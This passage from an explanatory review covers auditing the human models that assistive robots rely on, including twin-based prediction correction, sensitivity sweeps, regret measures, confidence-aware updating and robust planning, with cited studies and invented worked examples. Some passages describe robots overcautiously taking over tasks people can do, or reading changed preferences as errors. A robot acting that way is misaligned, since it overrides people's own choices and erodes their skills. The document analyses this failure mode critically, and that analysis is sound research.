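The method starts with questions that both the people and their twins have answered. The twins also answer the new question, and the software fits a rule that predicts their new answers from their old ones. It then applies this rule to the real people's old answers. For example, if twins who report trouble with jar lids also expect trouble with stiff keys, the software predicts trouble with stiff keys for the people who reported trouble with jar lids, even if their own twins were wrong about the lids. This works if the answers are related in the same way among twins as among people.

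Fan and colleagues first tried SYN-DIGITS on film ratings from 500 people. The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings. Adding each person's other ratings to the twin's instructions raised this to 0.41, and the best version of SYN-DIGITS raised it to 0.52. On Twin-2K-500, they tested 13 kinds of twin, and the best version for each kind improved the correlation by 11 to 417 percent. The largest gain was from a very low correlation of 0.06 to 0.30. A separate version, which predicts how a whole population's answers are distributed, reduced the error by 46 to 57 percent on two datasets.

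Under the formula for prediction-powered inference, a correlation of 0.30 would reduce the number of human answers needed by about 9 percent, and a correlation of 0.52 by about 27 percent. That would be useful to an auditor who needs hundreds of people. But the gains are for ratings and survey answers, and predictions of whether someone can open a door may not improve as much. The method also can't help when twins' answers are unrelated to those of the people they represent. The auditor still has to ask some people to try each new task to find out whether the correction has worked for it.

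## Testing the decisions and watching for failure in use

An auditor who has tested a robot's predictions still has to test what the robot does with them, because the size of an error doesn't show whether it affects a decision. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied a simulated agent that has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe its world, six are relevant to the task, such as the key's position, and six aren't, such as a colour. The researchers added noise to the predictions of a perfect model of this world. When the noise affected only the irrelevant numbers, the agent reached the goal 97 percent of the time. When it fell mainly on the relevant ones, the agent succeeded 37 percent of the time, although the two models' total errors were within 1 percent of each other.

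Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the numbers that mattered. But the researchers knew which numbers mattered because they had built the world, and they failed when they tried to estimate this from a learned model. Which numbers matter also depends on the task. The colour, for example, became decisive once it determined which of two goals was safe. An auditor of a household robot can't expect to know in advance which errors matter, so it is more practical to change the predictions and see whether the robot's choice changes.

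### A sensitivity sweep

1. Give each uncertain part of the human model a plausible range, including beta, the rate of other errors and the actions the person can take. Use tests with people to set the ranges where possible.
2. For every combination of values, recompute the score of each action open to the robot and record the winner.
3. Note where the winner changes.
4. Take the action the robot would choose on its current beliefs and calculate its regret under every other combination.
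5. Measure first whatever could cause the most regret.

Suppose a person can't tell the two keys apart and will need one of them on each of the next 100 mornings. The robot will be away for repairs on 20 of them. (All the numbers are invented.) If the robot does the task, it succeeds on 95 percent of the mornings when it is there, and the person guesses on the others, which gives 86 successes. If it teaches instead, it spends the first ten mornings on lessons, during which the person succeeds half the time. The person then does the task alone on the other 90, with success rate p. Teaching therefore yields 5 + 90p successes, which is more than doing the task yields if p is above 0.90. Under the Boltzmann rule, that requires a beta above 2.2.

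The person may forget the lessons and guess on one morning in ten, and the drawer may be too stiff for them on one morning in ten. The table shows how many successes teaching gains or loses compared with doing.

| Problems | Beta 2 | Beta 3 | Beta 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.7 | +4.7 | +7.4 |
| Forgetting | −5.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Stiff drawer | −8.7 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| Both | −11.7 | −6.5 | −4.4 |

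A robot that assumes beta is 3 and that neither problem will occur will teach. If just one of these assumptions is wrong, because beta is really 2 or one of the problems occurs, teaching reduces successes by at most 2.8. If beta is 2 and both problems occur, it reduces them by 11.7. An auditor who varied one assumption at a time would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

The drawer is the first thing to check, because when it is stiff, teaching is the worse choice at every beta in the table. Watching the person try the drawer on 30 mornings would have a 96 percent chance of revealing the problem.

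A sweep like this covers only errors that the model's parameters can express, so no setting of beta will reveal that people learn in a way the model doesn't allow. For tutoring software, *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes deriving a teaching plan from one model of how students learn, then simulating it on students who follow other models. Otherwise, according to the paper, simulations can overestimate how well a new way of teaching works.

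### Finding the mispredictions that mattered

Once a robot is in use, an auditor can look back for the predictions that led it astray. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, developed a way to do this for robots that move among people. They compare the plan the robot followed with the best plan it could have followed, given what people turned out to do:

regret = (probability of the best plan) − (probability of the plan the robot followed)

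The probabilities come from the robot's own planner, which is given people's actual behaviour instead of the predictions. If the planner uses a reward, each plan's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Using probabilities puts different situations on the same scale. In one simulated drive, the robot car wrongly expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved too sharply at a junction. Measured by the difference in rewards, the two errors were about equally bad, at 11.4 and 11.7, while the new measure gave 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

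Nakamura and colleagues ran 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The 20 drives with the highest regret overlapped by only 35 percent with the 20 where the predictions were least accurate. One drive had a large prediction error mainly because the model kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes, which made no difference to the robot. An older method flags a drive if it goes much worse than the robot predicted, and it flagged all 96, probably because the predictions were so poor. In a test with a real robot and a pedestrian, regret was 0.307 when a misprediction led to a collision, 0.053 when a misprediction was harmless and 0.078 when the prediction was right.

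Retraining the predictor on the 20 drives with the highest regret reduced the collision cost in difficult new drives by 65 percent, compared with 33 percent for 20 random drives. Retraining on all 76 available drives reduced it by 89 percent, so selecting by regret saves data, but more data still helps. These percentages are rough because the test included only three difficult drives.

More recent work on planning supports measuring decisions directly. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) finds that models with similar errors one step ahead can have very different regret over five steps. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) finds that a model of a vehicle's errors can help on average but not in every part of a manoeuvre, and recommends relying on such a model only for tested conditions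 and time spans.

Regret is harder to calculate in a home. A recording of a drive shows what the other cars did, and Nakamura and colleagues assume they would have done the same whatever the robot chose. If the robot fetches the keys, there is no record of which key the person would have taken. Luck also matters more. Someone who succeeds alone 98 percent of the time will fail on one morning in 50. In hindsight the robot should have helped that morning, even though leaving the task to them was the right decision given those odds. An auditor would have to average over many mornings, including some when the robot did not help.

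### Lowering trust while the robot is running

A robot can also watch for failures itself. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat beta as the robot's confidence in its human model, instead of as a fact about the person. The robot keeps a weight for each of several values of beta and updates the weights after every action it observes:

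new weight of beta = (old weight × probability of the action at that beta) / (sum of the same product over all values of beta)

Suppose a robot expects someone to walk towards the garden and considers only two values of beta. Each step goes towards the garden with probability 0.88 if beta is 2, and 0.50 if beta is 0. The robot starts with equal weights on the two values, so it predicts a step towards the garden with probability 0.69. If the person steps the other way, the weight on beta 2 falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.50), or 19 percent, and the prediction falls to 0.57. A second step the other way lowers the weight to 5 percent, and it would then take six steps towards the garden to bring it back above one half. Fisac and colleagues gradually discount older observations so that the weight can recover sooner.

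They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, updating beta made little difference. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that updated beta kept further from them and still arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low beta. When people headed for an unknown goal, the drone that updated beta kept about the same distance as the others and arrived several seconds sooner. Because these were recordings, nobody could react to the drone.

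Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested the method on a real robot in a room with up to five people. Their software can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. There were still some near misses, which the researchers attributed to tracking errors and mistakes in the human model. People also often changed course because of the robot, and the predictions didn't account for this.

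Copying this method into a power objective could backfire. A drone with a low beta gives people more room, which is sensible when it doesn't understand them. In Heitzig and Potham's formulas, however, a low beta means that the person chooses badly. If someone who always used the garden takes up woodwork, a robot that still assumes they want the garden will treat their new choices as mistakes, lower beta and start fetching their keys. The robot would need one number for the person's reliability and another for its trust in its model of them. When that trust is low, it should ask or watch before taking over.

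### Planning for several kinds of person

A robot can plan for a set of human models instead of just one. A worst-case planner chooses the action whose lowest score across the set is highest. An averaging planner gives each model a probability and chooses the action with the highest average score.

In the teaching example, doing the task yields at least 85 successes under every model in the table, while teaching may yield as few as 73, so a worst-case planner does the task. An averaging planner also does the task if all twelve models are equally likely. But if there is a 70 percent chance that neither problem occurs and a 10 percent chance of each of the other three rows, with the three betas equally likely, teaching yields 1.2 more successes on average. The worst-case planner would still do the task, because it ignores these probabilities.

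Sometimes a third plan is better than either. The robot could teach for ten mornings and then go back to fetching the keys whenever it is there. Under all twelve models, this yields more successes than only fetching the keys, and it is never more than 2.2 successes behind the best plan. It assumes that the person remembers the lessons with little practice. A designer who finds large regret in a sweep should look for more options as well as better data.

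*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) explains that exact worst-case planning is often impractical because it takes too much computation when people and robots can move in many ways, and that a plan that is safe in a simplified version of the problem may not be safe in the original. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) takes the averaging approach. It builds plans for a wide range of human behaviour and uses 150 simulated human policies to compare them with plans made for only a few.

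The bigger problem with worst cases is overcaution. If the set includes a person who always guesses, a robot that plans for the worst case will treat everyone as incapable and take over every task it can do better than that person. People would then lose practice, and the low prediction could come true. Lu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when their predictions filled most of the free space in the room and the robot became too hesitant. They fixed it by having the robot assume that people who were standing still would not suddenly start walking fast.

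Several methods limit caution by considering only realistic human behaviour. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) uses the human model only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, then guards against all the likely ones. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) searches for human movements that look natural but make an assistive robot fail. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), the robot keeps a short list of what the person may intend and asks for help when necessary to keep risk at a level the user sets. Asking seems the most useful of these methods in a home, where a question takes a few seconds and a needless takeover may last for months.

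### From seconds to months

The calculations behind these methods also work for abilities that change over months, but the evidence arrives much more slowly. Lu and colleagues' camera recorded each person's position 30 times a second, whereas a household robot may see one attempt at the keys each morning. Suppose an illness lowers someone's success rate from 88 to 70 percent. A robot that initially considers both rates equally likely would need to see about 26 attempts, on average, before the odds favoured the lower rate by 19 to 1. Mornings when the robot fetched the keys itself wouldn't count towards that total, because the person would have made no attempt.

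Tutoring software is a closer precedent, because it has to decide when to stop helping. González-Brenes and Huang (2015) argue in *Your model is predictive* that researchers should judge a student model by the teaching it leads to. One of their measures replays the tutor's decisions on real students' records, counting how many exercises it would have set and how well students did after the point where it would have stopped. But those students had kept practising, so their later answers may make a tutor that stops early look better than it is. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) finds that such tests also become unreliable when the policy being tested differs greatly from the one that produced the records, and that their reliability depends on how well calibrated the student model is.

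Offline tests can still pick out good policies. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used an offline test to choose teaching policies for a game, then tried them on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy beat random and expert-designed ones, improving a measure of achievement by 32 percent. A similar trial of a household robot would take much longer and involve far fewer people.

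As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have tested a human model inside a power or welfare objective with real people. Heitzig and Potham describe assessment with human subjects as "crucially needed" and still to come. Ellis and colleagues tried their coding assistant with programmers but didn't test whether the human model used to train it predicted them correctly. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) comes closer to checking a human model. It replaced the simulated people in a test of AI assistants with three real participants, and the assistant's pass rates stayed similar. But the participants acted inside a simulator, the assistant had no power objective, and the project leaves simulating people with different levels of skill to future work.
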